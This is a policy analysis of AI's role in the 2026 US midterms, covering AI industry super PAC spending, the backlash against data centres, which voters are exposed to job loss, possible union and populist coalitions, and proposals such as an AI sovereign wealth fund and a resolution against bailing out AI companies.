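The networks' biggest fight was over a House seat in New York City, in the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Together, that was more than two-fifths of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also advocated regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

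After that, the networks largely stayed away from close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested seats in the general election. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres and AI systems that are supposed to automate their jobs. Another explanation is that the committees wanted influence rather than a change of majority. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes a strategy of giving modest sums to near-certain winners, which earns goodwill and makes a committee's record look better. Both explanations could be true. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash a week before the vote, so it was not short of money for close races.

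The exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Graham had said in a debate that "we need to build data centers". Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", put up a website under that name and cited the industry's support for Graham to support the nickname. Andrews won with 51.1 per cent of the vote to Graham's 46.7 per cent.

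The table shows six competitive races that Sataua and White describe.

| Race | Spending by the AI networks | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for the Republican | Democrat, after the Republican conceded |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for the Democrat; Public First: $857,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
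| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against the Republican | Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for the Republican, in the primary | Democrat |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for the Republican | Republican, over an independent |

Both networks backed winners and losers, and a network's position on regulation doesn't predict the results. A candidate's party predicts them much better, since no Democrat in the table lost. In Florida, the candidate backed by the network that wants light regulation beat the one backed by the network that wants strict rules, presumably because the winner was a Democrat in a good year for Democrats.

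White calculates that crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called and spent $74.7 million on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent against Sherrod Brown in Ohio, so the total is weak evidence about AI.

The AI industry had hoped to frighten politicians, as cryptocurrency companies did in 2024. The super PAC Leading the Future started with about $100 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Candidates who watched the South Carolina race might now prefer not to receive money from the industry.

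### How much AI had to do with the result

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. That claim is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much the anger helped. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and in 2026 far more voters were concerned about the cost of living than about AI. Ruddock, who is sympathetic to the campaigns against data centres, also warns that statewide and national victories rarely depend on one issue. She mentions corruption and violence by immigration officers among voters' other concerns.

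South Carolina is the best candidate for a race that data centres decided. Andrews won by 4.4 points. A person who switches from one candidate to the other takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so the margin changes by twice the share of voters who switch. Data centres would have decided the race if they had moved

4.4 / 2 = 2.2 per cent

of voters from Graham to Andrews. That is not many, and South Carolinians had heard a great deal about the subject. On the other hand, only 3 per cent of voters nationally had called data centres their most important issue, and some of those would have voted for a Democrat anyway. Andrews herself put data centres in a list with lower costs, health care and ending a war. The nickname could also have worked for a reason that has little to do with AI, because it told voters that Graham belonged to her donors.

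Nationally, votes about AI are hard to separate from votes about the economy. Candidates such as El-Sayed presented data centres as one reason life had become expensive, so a voter who told a pollster that prices were their main concern may have been responding to a message about data centres. Researchers could learn more by checking whether Republicans lost more support in counties with a planned data centre than in similar counties without one.

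The 41 local ballot measures are clearer evidence because they were only about data centres. In Ohio, which had 21 of them, some towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts and others banned all data centres. But none of the measures was about what should happen to people who lose their work to AI.

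## Which coalitions could form around job loss

People who lose work to AI are scattered across thousands of offices and, unlike opponents of a data centre, have no single building to object to. They will probably need allies to win anything, and their most likely allies want different things.

### Why scattered losses are hard to organise around

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to act on an interest that all their members share. A law that protects clerks protects every clerk, including those who did nothing to get it passed. Someone who considers only their own interest will therefore join a campaign if

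p × g > c,

where g is what they would gain if it succeeded, p is how much their own effort adds to its chance of success, and c is what the effort costs them.

Suppose a factory is about to close and each of its 1,000 workers would lose $20,000. If one more person at the protests raises the chance of saving it by half a percentage point, joining is worth $100 to each worker, which may be enough to justify giving up an evening. For an office worker with a one-in-twenty chance of losing $20,000 to AI, a law that removed the danger would be worth $1,000. But one person might raise a national campaign's chance of success by only one in a million, so joining is worth a tenth of a cent to that worker.

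These numbers are invented, and taken literally the formula predicts that hardly anyone would vote, so people must have other motives too. But it explains why Olson thought large groups survive mainly by offering things that only members can get. Construction unions do this when they train apprentices and refer members to employers. Most insurance clerks have no such organisation, and a graduate who was never hired has no colleagues to organise with.

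Stephen Lerner, a union organiser for 50 years, thinks people join unions for more than a raise. In Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he argues that unions grow when they belong to a larger movement. The Justice for Janitors campaign, which he worked on, is a good counterexample to Olson because it organised more than 100,000 cleaners, who also work in small crews scattered over many buildings.

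Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, expects office workers to be good at politics because they write, analyse data and do marketing for a living. "They know their congressman’s phone number," he told Fortune. These skills make it easier to take part, but they don't help people who are waiting for somebody else to start.

### Where the exposed workers live

*The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) combines data on how people use Claude with local employment figures. It counts tasks that people hand over to the model (automation) twice as heavily as tasks they do with its help (augmentation). Of the 100 most exposed American counties, 62 voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, and these contain three-quarters of the group's population. Between 14 and 19 per cent of their workers are in occupations where people already use AI more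 for automation than for augmentation.

The differences between states are smaller than this suggests. Massachusetts, New York and California score between 13 and 17 per cent, and even the least exposed states, including Mississippi, Wyoming and Nevada, score 10 or 11. Arizona and Georgia, which often decide presidential elections, are among the top 15.

Muro and colleagues warn that exposure did not cause these places to vote Democratic. Graduates tend to work in offices and to vote for Democrats, which would produce the same map. Bove (2026), in *AI anxiety is mostly a blue state problem*, adds that this pattern could hurt the party, because Democrats govern many of the exposed places and voters there may blame them if jobs disappear.

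Chakravorti's team at Digital Planet estimates in *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* that 9.3 million jobs are at risk over the next two to five years. The figure ranges from 2.7 to 19.5 million depending on how fast employers adopt AI. Workers in the vulnerable jobs earn about $757 billion a year in total, or roughly $81,000 each. The estimate deliberately leaves out jobs that AI creates, so it is closer to a count of people who might have to change jobs than to a forecast of unemployment.

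News coverage has mismatched the study's income and job figures. *Forget the Rust Belt or the Sun Belt* (Angelo, 2026) pairs $200 billion of lost income with the 9.3 million jobs. That would be about $21,500 a job, far too little for programmers and financial analysts. The $200 billion is the low end of the study's range and corresponds to its lower estimate of jobs.

Chakravorti calls the places at risk the "Wired Belt". They include San Jose, Seattle, Boston and New York, but the suburbs of Philadelphia, Atlanta, Phoenix and Detroit are more interesting politically because they are in swing states, where elections are close. In 2024, for example, Donald Trump won Wisconsin by roughly 29,000 votes. Chakravorti estimates that swing states have a sixth of the vulnerable jobs. That is slightly less than their share of the American population, which is about 18 per cent for the seven states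 usually counted.

Individual voters differ less by party than counties do. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, used a Gallup panel of American workers and found that 27.8 per cent of Democrats and 22.5 per cent of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025. The gap disappeared once they compared people with similar education, occupations and industries. Similar shares of Democrats (14.1 per cent) and Republicans (13.1 per cent) told Gallup it was somewhat or very likely that technology or AI would eliminate their own job within five years. So neither party starts with a large lead among people who fear for their own jobs.

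### Will office workers turn to the radical right?

An earlier Brookings study of automation in general found Republican congressional districts slightly more exposed than Democratic ones. It estimated that machines could do 47.5 per cent of tasks in districts that voted Republican in 2018 and 44.7 per cent in those that voted Democratic. Republican districts had more factory, transport and low-skill service work.

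In Western Europe, exposure to automation has gone together with support for the radical right. Im and others (2019) found that workers at risk of automation were more likely to vote for radical-right parties, especially if they were just about managing on their incomes. Anelli and others (2021) examined the spread of industrial robots in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which occupation each person would probably have had before the robots came, rather than using present jobs, because a welder who lost his job to a robot may now drive a van. They then combined this estimate with how easily machines could do the work and how fast the country was installing robots. People more exposed on this measure were more likely to support the radical right.

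Anelli and others also found that regional averages hid much of the distress, because automation creates winners and losers in the same town. The county map of AI exposure has the same weakness, since a thriving suburb may contain both an engineer who sells AI to banks and an analyst whom a bank no longer needs.

Office workers may react differently from factory workers, partly because graduates are less inclined to vote for the radical right. Radical-right politicians have also said little to them, since in parliament they mostly describe AI as an opportunity. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) found that AI adoption raised the Democratic vote in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, both because moderates rewarded a better local economy and because new jobs attracted educated people who lean left. But this evidence comes from places where AI created jobs, and the same moderates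 might punish the party in power if jobs disappeared.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Brookings paper just accidentally explained Zohran Mamdani*, argues that professionals who fear job loss are already moving left. Mamdani, New York's democratic socialist mayor, endorsed candidates who defeated established Democrats in the June 2026 congressional primaries, and Manhattan is among the counties most exposed to AI. But nobody has shown that workers in the exposed occupations voted differently from their neighbours. They make up at most a fifth of workers in the most exposed counties, and New Yorkers have other reasons to worry about money, such as rent.

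The European finding about people who are just about managing is a reason for caution. An accountant who expects to lose their salary resembles those voters in one respect, because both still have something to lose. Chakravorti notes that Wired Belt voters lean Democratic but moved to the right in 2024.

### Sanders and Bannon

On 15 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, spoke one after the other at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, organised the event. Both men demanded tougher rules and attacked the power of the technology companies. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Sanders often uses the word "oligarchs" too.

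Sanders and Bannon disagree about China. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology altogether. The difference affects workers because American employers will resist any limit on AI that doesn't also apply to their Chinese competitors. It would also be hard to negotiate a pause with China while cutting it off from American technology.

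The two sides have both signed a declaration of 33 principles, which the institute published in March 2026. The principles include a ban on legal personhood for AI and criminal liability for executives responsible for some serious harms, but none of the declaration's five main headings is about jobs or incomes. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters from Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck to the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and the American Federation of Teachers. In the institute's polling, 83 per cent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. Politicians are unlikely to campaign against that position, so the result is little evidence of how the alliance would hold up in a vote on taxes or benefits.

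Republicans and Democrats in Congress have worked together on more modest measures, such as the Hawley and Warner bill on reporting job cuts and the Senate vote on state AI rules, neither of which required much spending. Left-wing and right-wing populists will probably find it easier to demand information or block a favour to the industry than to agree on what workers who lose their jobs should receive.

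Each side also risks losing its own supporters. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) accused Sanders and union leaders of allying with "the fascist right", and a Democrat running for the presidential nomination could expect milder versions of that complaint. AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* reports that Bannon said technology bosses "unite the populist left and right" and called Trump's closeness to them a trap. If Trump keeps his alliance with the industry, Bannon's listeners will have to choose between the two men.

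### Office workers and construction workers

Ginny Hogan argues in *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (Jacobin, 2026) that unions disagree about AI because data centres create jobs now, AI may eliminate jobs later, and the jobs "largely belong to different sets of people".

Data centres do create construction jobs. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that spending on data centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026. Excluding data centres, private non-residential construction was nearly 8 per cent lower in June than a year earlier. Unions have about a third of the data centre work, three times their share of construction as a whole. In Northern Virginia, a local branch of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) has taken on hundreds of apprentices.

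Don Slaiman, an official of that branch, wrote in The New York Times in August that the public should welcome data centres. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in The Guardian that unions should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible. Both men were representing their members sensibly. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, pay falls in office jobs but rises elsewhere, so an electrician could gain from AI first by building data centres and later by being hard to replace.

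Some manual workers are at risk too. Driverless taxis and lorries threaten drivers' jobs, and Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters, a union with many drivers, wants a federal rule requiring a safety driver in every robotaxi. O'Brien has grown closer to Trump, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026), so a campaign that included the Teamsters would have access to the White House that most unions lack. Electricians could also lose work, because they depend on office workers as customers, and people who lose their jobs are unlikely to have their kitchens rewired.

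Lerner argues that the construction unions misjudge their own interests. The share of American construction workers in a union has fallen from 80 per cent at the end of the Second World War to 11 per cent now. He blames part of the fall on unions concentrating on the best-paid large projects and leaving ordinary building to non-union firms. He says that building Washington's metro had this effect in the 1970s and 1980s, and that data centres could do the same. But construction unions lost members across the country in those decades, including in cities that built no metro, so the example is weaker evidence than he suggests. His warning that the work will run out is stronger, because if AI is a bubble, data-centre construction should stop when it bursts.

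The AFL-CIO, the federation that most large American unions belong to, has tried to satisfy both sides. Its June 2026 convention passed a resolution that acknowledged the threat to workers and endorsed "responsible data center growth" with union labour. Mills Rodrigo thinks this caution has kept unions from leading the popular opposition to data centres. Many workers also have a reason to hesitate because their retirement savings are in a stock market that AI companies are holding up.

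Shorter hours might suit both groups better than any position on data centres. Shawn Fain, who leads the car workers' union, has been pressing for a 32-hour week, which an analyst and a welder could both want. But many office workers have no union to ask for it. *Unions look beyond their rolls to build a new movement* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that state labour federations have started to address non-members with a broad populist programme. That could reach office workers, though it offers them none of the members-only benefits that Olson thought large organisations depend on.

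Hogan's article suggests another route. Construction workers are among the few workers AI companies urgently need, so their unions could demand job protection and a share of profits for everyone in exchange for their labour. The unions would be using their own bargaining power, and perhaps giving up some of their members' wages, to help office workers they don't know. Unions have done such things out of solidarity, but an electrician who was out of work three years ago may not vote for it.

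### Unions and creative workers

Writers top the Tufts list of vulnerable occupations, with 57 per cent of their jobs at risk, ahead of programmers and web designers at 55 per cent. Actors and screenwriters already have strong unions. SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, supported the "pro-human" declaration, as did the teachers' union and a technology institute run by the AFL-CIO. Like other unions, those representing actors and screenwriters want a say in how employers use AI.

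Creative workers also want payment for the use of their work in training AI, which most workers do not ask for. An illustrator can object that a company trained its model on her drawings without paying, and ask for a licence fee. A payroll clerk's work also helped train the software, perhaps through years of corrected spreadsheets, but the employer owns the spreadsheets. Copyright can therefore give creative workers a separate settlement, and legislators discussing AI regulation have so far talked more about copyright than displacement. If an alliance won payments for artists first, it might lose many of its best-known speakers before it won anything for clerks.

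Some unions have partnered with AI companies. The American Federation of Teachers runs a training academy for schoolteachers with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its president, Randi Weingarten, spoke beside Sanders in April and asked Congress to keep humans in charge, but her union does not support a national moratorium on data centres. Teachers may reasonably want both training and restrictions, but a novelist suing one of the three companies may find it harder to see the teachers as allies.

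The 2023 strikes remain the best example of joint action, because actors and writers struck the same studios at the same time. Outside Hollywood, this alliance consists mostly of signatures on the declaration.

### Job-loss campaigners, data centre opponents and AI safety groups

Some AI safety campaigners fear that very advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone. People who oppose a data centre usually worry about their electricity bills. Both groups, like people worried about jobs, have an interest in slowing the industry down, and Sanders has tried to unite all three. He had already proposed the national moratorium on data centres, and at the assembly in September he announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

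AI safety groups gain public support from a coalition around job loss. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI is "the only issue" on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Sanders are on the same side. In return, the institute can offer up to $8 million for advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

People who think AI is overhyped are uncomfortable with these allies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) mentions the objection that fear of an apocalypse is a form of hype and distracts from harm on a human scale. Yet Meredith Whittaker of Signal, who has said that the venture capital business depends on hype, endorsed the same declaration as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who warn about losing control of AI. People can agree that a company should answer for what it sells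 while disagreeing completely about what its products will be able to do.

Local data center opponents, AI safety groups and job-loss campaigners would find it hard to agree on when to stop campaigning. A data center developer could satisfy many local opponents by paying for its own power plant and saving water, but that would give the safety groups nothing and might bring more AI into offices. A ban on superintelligence would satisfy the safety groups while existing models went on replacing junior analysts. Job-loss campaigners are the most likely to end up with nothing, because a council or legislature can meet the other two groups' demands without helping displaced workers.

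The voters behind such an alliance are numerous but not very committed. In a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, 1 per cent said AI drove their vote, though respondents named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries Democrats should crack down on. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) quotes Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, as saying voters were angry that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. Many groups could appeal to that mood, but a campaign can't infer from it which bill to put first.

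### The coalition for rapid adoption

People who want AI to spread quickly have fewer of these problems. In September 2026, OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and the data centre operator QTS joined five construction unions in the American Infrastructure Alliance. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance plans campaigns in seven states, including Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania, to persuade officials to set standards for data centres instead of banning them.

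This is the kind of group Olson expected to organise well. It has few members, each has a great deal at stake, and they can exchange benefits. Technology companies give contracts to union labour, and the unions lobby against moratoriums. In May, the IBEW had already urged its members to write to Congress. Electricians are also more persuasive advocates to politicians than investors are.

The alliance's poll in Ohio found that 67 per cent of people disliked data centres and 18 per cent liked them. The alliance says opinion reversed when respondents heard that data centres would pledge to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and pay taxes. But respondents were judging a promise, and people whose bills have risen may want to see it kept before they support data centres.

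Governments that want growth are less dependable coalition members. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes how the Trump administration sided with the industry and issued an executive order in December 2025 telling officials to sue states that regulate AI and withhold money from them. Governors have responded to voters sooner. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had recruited data centres for years, but in August he halted approvals and said the companies had "dug their own grave". Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, celebrated a $20 billion investment by Amazon in 2025 and tightened the rules a year later.

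The unions and the companies could also fall out. Electricians earn money while a data centre is being built, but investors need it to earn money for years afterwards, partly from wages that other workers lose. Hogan says Meta has tried to avoid union labour on its sites. If more companies do the same, or if the boom ends, the unions will have much less reason to defend the industry.

### Three proposals and who would back them

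The table shows each group's known or likely position on a data centre moratorium, longer unemployment insurance and a public stake in AI companies. The main positions on the moratorium are on record. Those on the other two policies are mostly guesses based on what each group stands to gain.

| Group | Data centre moratorium | Longer unemployment insurance | Public stake in AI firms |
|---|---|---|---|
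| Construction unions | Oppose | Would probably back | Might back, if building continues |
| Office workers' union (Turner) | Opposes new data centres | Would probably back | Would probably back |
| Teachers' union | Does not support a national one | Would probably back | Unclear |
| Freelance writers and artists | Unclear | Little to gain | Might prefer payment for their own work |
| Sanders and his allies | Back | Would probably back | Back |
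| Populist right | Divided | Probably divided | Unclear |
| Local data centre opponents | Back | No particular interest | Might oppose |
| AI safety groups | Would probably back | No particular interest | Might oppose |
| AI companies and investors | Oppose | Little reason to object | Investors would probably object |

The moratorium has the most energetic supporters, but unions disagree about it. It also has a collective action problem. Jamison (2026) expects, in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America's Data Centers*, that the elections will push projects from some states to others and make AI more expensive to provide. A clerk in New York gains little job protection if the software runs in another state. A town that blocks a data center to protect its water and view has got what it wanted, so it has little reason to help the clerk press for a national ban.

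Longer unemployment insurance would offend the fewest groups. Construction workers might be surprisingly keen, because they are used to waiting between projects. But American unemployment insurance normally requires a record of recent employment, so it would miss many freelancers and graduates who never got a first job. Employers pay for it through payroll taxes and might resist an increase. The biggest problem is that few people campaign for a benefit they hope never to need, which may be one reason politicians rarely propose compensation.

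A public stake in AI companies would unite people who otherwise have little in common. Sanders has proposed that the government take shares in the companies and pay people $1,000 a year from them, and he spent an hour in June discussing public ownership with Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to *Bernie Sanders*, Fortune's page of coverage about him. Everybody, including electricians, would receive something. But $1,000 is little more than 1 per cent of what the average worker in the Tufts estimate would lose, and the payment would give the public a reason to want AI companies to grow. Data centre opponents and safety groups could therefore leave the coalition, and so could anyone who thinks the shares are about to collapse.

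A bargain might win support from more of these groups than any single proposal. A state could let data centre construction continue with union labour, require developers to pay for their own electricity, and tax them to fund longer unemployment benefits. Construction unions and many office workers could accept that. Residents who oppose a nearby data centre on any terms would not, and they were the group winning elections in November 2026.

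## How well the political messages hold up under different outcomes

Politicians have to choose what to say about AI and work before anyone knows how many jobs AI will eliminate. If they guess wrong, their diagnosis will look foolish, their remedy may do nothing for the people who need help, and their allies may stop supporting them.

Three outcomes cover most of what people expect. In the slow outcome, AI spreads over decades, few people lose their jobs, and unemployment stays between 4 and 5 per cent. In the crash outcome, the investment boom ends in a deep recession, and many of the people who lose their jobs were never competing with AI. In the displacement outcome, the economy grows fast but employers need far fewer office workers, and unemployment stays near 12 per cent, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. The crash and the displacement could also happen together.

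The ratings in this table are judgements about seven messages now in use. Each cell gives, in order, whether the diagnosis would be true, whether the remedy would help, and how support for the message would change.

| Message | Slow spread | Crash | Lasting displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes jobs worse instead of removing them | True; helps; holds | Beside the point; helps little; weakens | Partly true; helps people still in work; splits |
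| Workers lose in boom or bust | Mostly false; helps a little; fades | True; helps slowly; grows | True for office workers; helps in part; holds |
| AI is the new NAFTA | Premature; helps with other harms; fades | True only if it covers a bust; too late; holds | True; helps in part; grows |
| The owners of AI are taking workers' income | Partly true; small payment; lukewarm | Unconvincing; payment shrinks; weakens | True; helps if AI companies keep the profits; grows |
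| No bailout for AI companies | Untested; does nothing; holds | True; helps if aid to workers follows; comes under strain | Beside the point; helps little; fades |
| AI brings blue-collar jobs | Partly true; helps builders; holds | False; no help; collapses | Partly true; little for office workers; splits |
| Growth first, with help if needed | True; little help needed; holds | False; help comes late; collapses | Half true; depends on the help; splits |

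### Worse jobs, and losing either way

Brian Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI disrupted. In the podcast episode *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he describes bosses using the technology as leverage to make work less skilled and less secure. The remedy is to give workers more say over the technology, which some unions have already won. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reports that journalists at Politico won an arbitration case that forced the site's owner to shut down two error-prone AI tools. The largest American nurses' union wants the right to approve any technology that affects patient care.

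These measures suit the slow outcome, in which most people keep their jobs and can bargain over their terms. In a recession, a union has less power because the employer has plenty of applicants. In the displacement outcome, a contract that forbids AI layoffs would protect union members until it expired, but it would not protect people the employer never hired. Campaigners would also have to explain why they had said AI would not remove jobs. They could avoid most of that embarrassment by saying from the start only that AI makes jobs worse.

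Conor Lynch's article for In These Times (December 2026) has the subtitle "Boom or bust, the artificial intelligence industry is already a disaster for workers." People can use this message without predicting which of the three outcomes will happen, and it would be right in two of them. Jacobin's *The AI Gold Rush Is Cover for a Class War* (2025) had similarly argued that AI companies had become too big to fail and were using their position to attack labour.

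The message that people will lose whether AI is overhyped or replaces workers holds up worst if AI turns out to be moderately useful and the boom ends gently. People who had heard this message for years might notice that they hadn't lost. The message also overlooks workers who would gain from a boom, such as electricians.

AI Now Institute's *Promote an Economic Agenda That Decenters AI* proposes a remedy that fits the "boom or bust" message, which names none itself. It points out that AI companies produced more than 80 per cent of American stock market gains in 2025, and calls for investment in other industries that offer good jobs. This investment would make a crash less damaging if it began early enough. In the displacement outcome, it would help only if those industries needed people for work that AI could not do. A home-care service might meet that condition, but a new insurance company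 would not.

### The NAFTA comparison

Many Americans blame factory closures on the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect between the United States, Canada and Mexico in 1994. In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, Perriello (2026), a Democrat who ran for Congress in rural Virginia, compares NAFTA to federal preemption, meaning a national law that stops states from regulating AI. He recalls that he had planned not to mention AI for the first few months of his campaign, but voters asked him about it at every event in the first week.

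Reframing America's *A.I. is the New NAFTA*, a newsletter article advising Democrats, describes a "NAFTA route", in which AI works and companies lay off millions of people, and a "2008 route", in which AI companies fail and the government bails them out. In both cases, voters expect Democrats to abandon them because they believe the party did so before. The article recommends slowing down and halting new data centres.

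This version holds up better than Perriello's headline because it accounts for a crash. But halting construction after a recession had begun would not prevent the recession and would put builders out of work. In the slow outcome, politicians would be warning of a disaster that had not come, though state AI laws could still protect people from other harms.

The NAFTA comparison fits the displacement outcome best, but imperfectly. AI job losses are diffuse, as Garekar notes, while a factory closes on a known day in a known town. Economists also dispute how many jobs were lost because of NAFTA. *A.I. is the New NAFTA* concedes that robots may have done more of the damage, but argues that this strengthens the parallel with AI. One reader commented that he had lost his job as a cabinet-maker under NAFTA, and that his colleagues were all supposed to become coders but most ended up making cabinets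 for less money. If AI has a similar effect, the harm will show up more in wages than in unemployment.

Federal preemption of state AI laws already has opponents in both parties. According to the Institute for Law & AI, supporters of the proposed 2025 ban on state rules renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it from ten years to five and tied it to federal broadband money before the Senate rejected it. The Economic Policy Institute's *How a ban on enforcing state AI regulation harms worker power* called the ban a giveaway to large technology companies. On the right, the Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* objected to overriding state laws without replacing them with federal standards.

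However, these allies are defending states' right to regulate, and states have limited power over displacement. A state can require employers to give notice of layoffs, but it cannot stop a company from moving the work to another state and automating it there. If displacement became severe, the coalition would have to decide whether it wanted a strong federal law.

Perriello lost to the Republican incumbent (Zimmermann, 2026, *Republican John McGuire survives election scare against Tom Perriello*). Trump had carried the district by 12 points (Poole, 2026, *McGuire and Perriello*), so Perriello's defeat is weak evidence about the message. Perriello also held several town halls on data centres and told Baratta they were meant to build a coalition as well as win votes (Baratta, 2026, *Can Tom Perriello Win Back His Old Seat, 18 Years Later?*).

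### Public ownership of AI companies

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders argues that the owners of AI are taking wealth that belongs to everyone, because AI models learned from humanity's collective knowledge. In June 2026 he introduced a bill that would make the largest AI companies hand over half their shares to a public fund as a one-time tax (Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The tax would apply to companies with AI sales of at least $200 million a year, according to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

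The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its market value every year. If all of that went to the roughly 340 million people in the United States, each would receive

0.05 × $7 trillion / 340 million ≈ $1,030 a year.

In the slow outcome, the payment might stay near that level. Alaska paid every resident $1,000 from its own fund in 2025. In a crash that cut the price of AI shares by 70 per cent, the payment would fall to about $310. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would not have paid for the shares, but the public would own half of them. Households would lose most of the payment during a recession, when they needed it most.

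If AI replaced workers on a large scale and the shares tripled in value, the payment would be about $3,090, while the average vulnerable worker in the Tufts estimate earns about $81,000. To give everyone $15,000 a year, the fund would have to be worth $102 trillion, nearly 15 times its estimated value.

If AI displaced workers but competition kept AI companies' profits low, the payment would shrink as jobs disappeared. Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to raise taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centres, which Garekar describes, would work better in that case because it would also tax profitable companies that use AI but don't develop it.

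Public ownership has supporters outside the left. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that President Trump has expressed interest. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, though not one that takes half of OpenAI. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggests that the companies may support a fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Wilkins and Tucker's *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) defends public stakes from the left, arguing that critics overlook the civic benefits.

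Critics quoted by The Center Square say the bill would drive AI companies abroad. The bill has rules against that, which would apply to any company still managed from the United States. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) raises a harder problem: the government would have a reason never to let the companies fail. The bill forbids using the fund's money for a bailout, but a future Congress could use other money, and voters who received a yearly payment might want it to.

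The commission that voted the public's shares would have a similar conflict, because the bill requires it to promote both worker welfare and financial solvency. If an AI company earned most of its revenue by replacing clerks, the commissioners could not fully do both.

### Refusing a bailout

Thirteen House Democrats, led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, introduced a resolution on 29 October 2026 against rescuing AI companies if the bubble bursts (Congressional Progressive Caucus, *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout*, 2026). The resolution's text (Casar, 2026) compares the AI boom with the technology bubble of the 1990s and the housing bubble of the 2000s. The economy took until January 2005 to recover the jobs lost after the technology bubble burst in 2000, and unemployment reached almost 10 per cent after the housing bubble.

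The resolution would have insolvent AI companies go through ordinary bankruptcy. Executives who took excessive risks or broke the law would pay penalties and give back their gains, including any yachts and "survival bunkers". The resolution also calls for federal spending to create jobs, protection for pension savers, strong unemployment insurance, and benefits that start automatically in a downturn. But it is nonbinding, as Luckey (2026) points out in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*, so it would not pay anyone by itself.

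The resolution was written for a crash, and its aid for workers would be useful in one. Its refusal to help financial firms is riskier. It opposes special assistance to "insolvent artificial intelligence-related firms or financial firms with exposure" to AI, and does not make clear whether that includes a solvent bank facing a run. If such a bank failed because the central bank refused to lend to it, companies with no connection to AI could lose credit and lay people off.

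Nearly everyone can support the message against bailouts before a crash. The American Federation of Teachers and the Future of Life Institute both endorsed the resolution, and *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (Bolt, 2026) urged Republicans to embrace it as a defence of free markets. During a crash, people whose retirement savings were falling might prefer a rescue. Democrats may have to make that choice themselves. *‘Let Them Fail’* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that they have since won the House and that Waters is expected to chair its financial committee.

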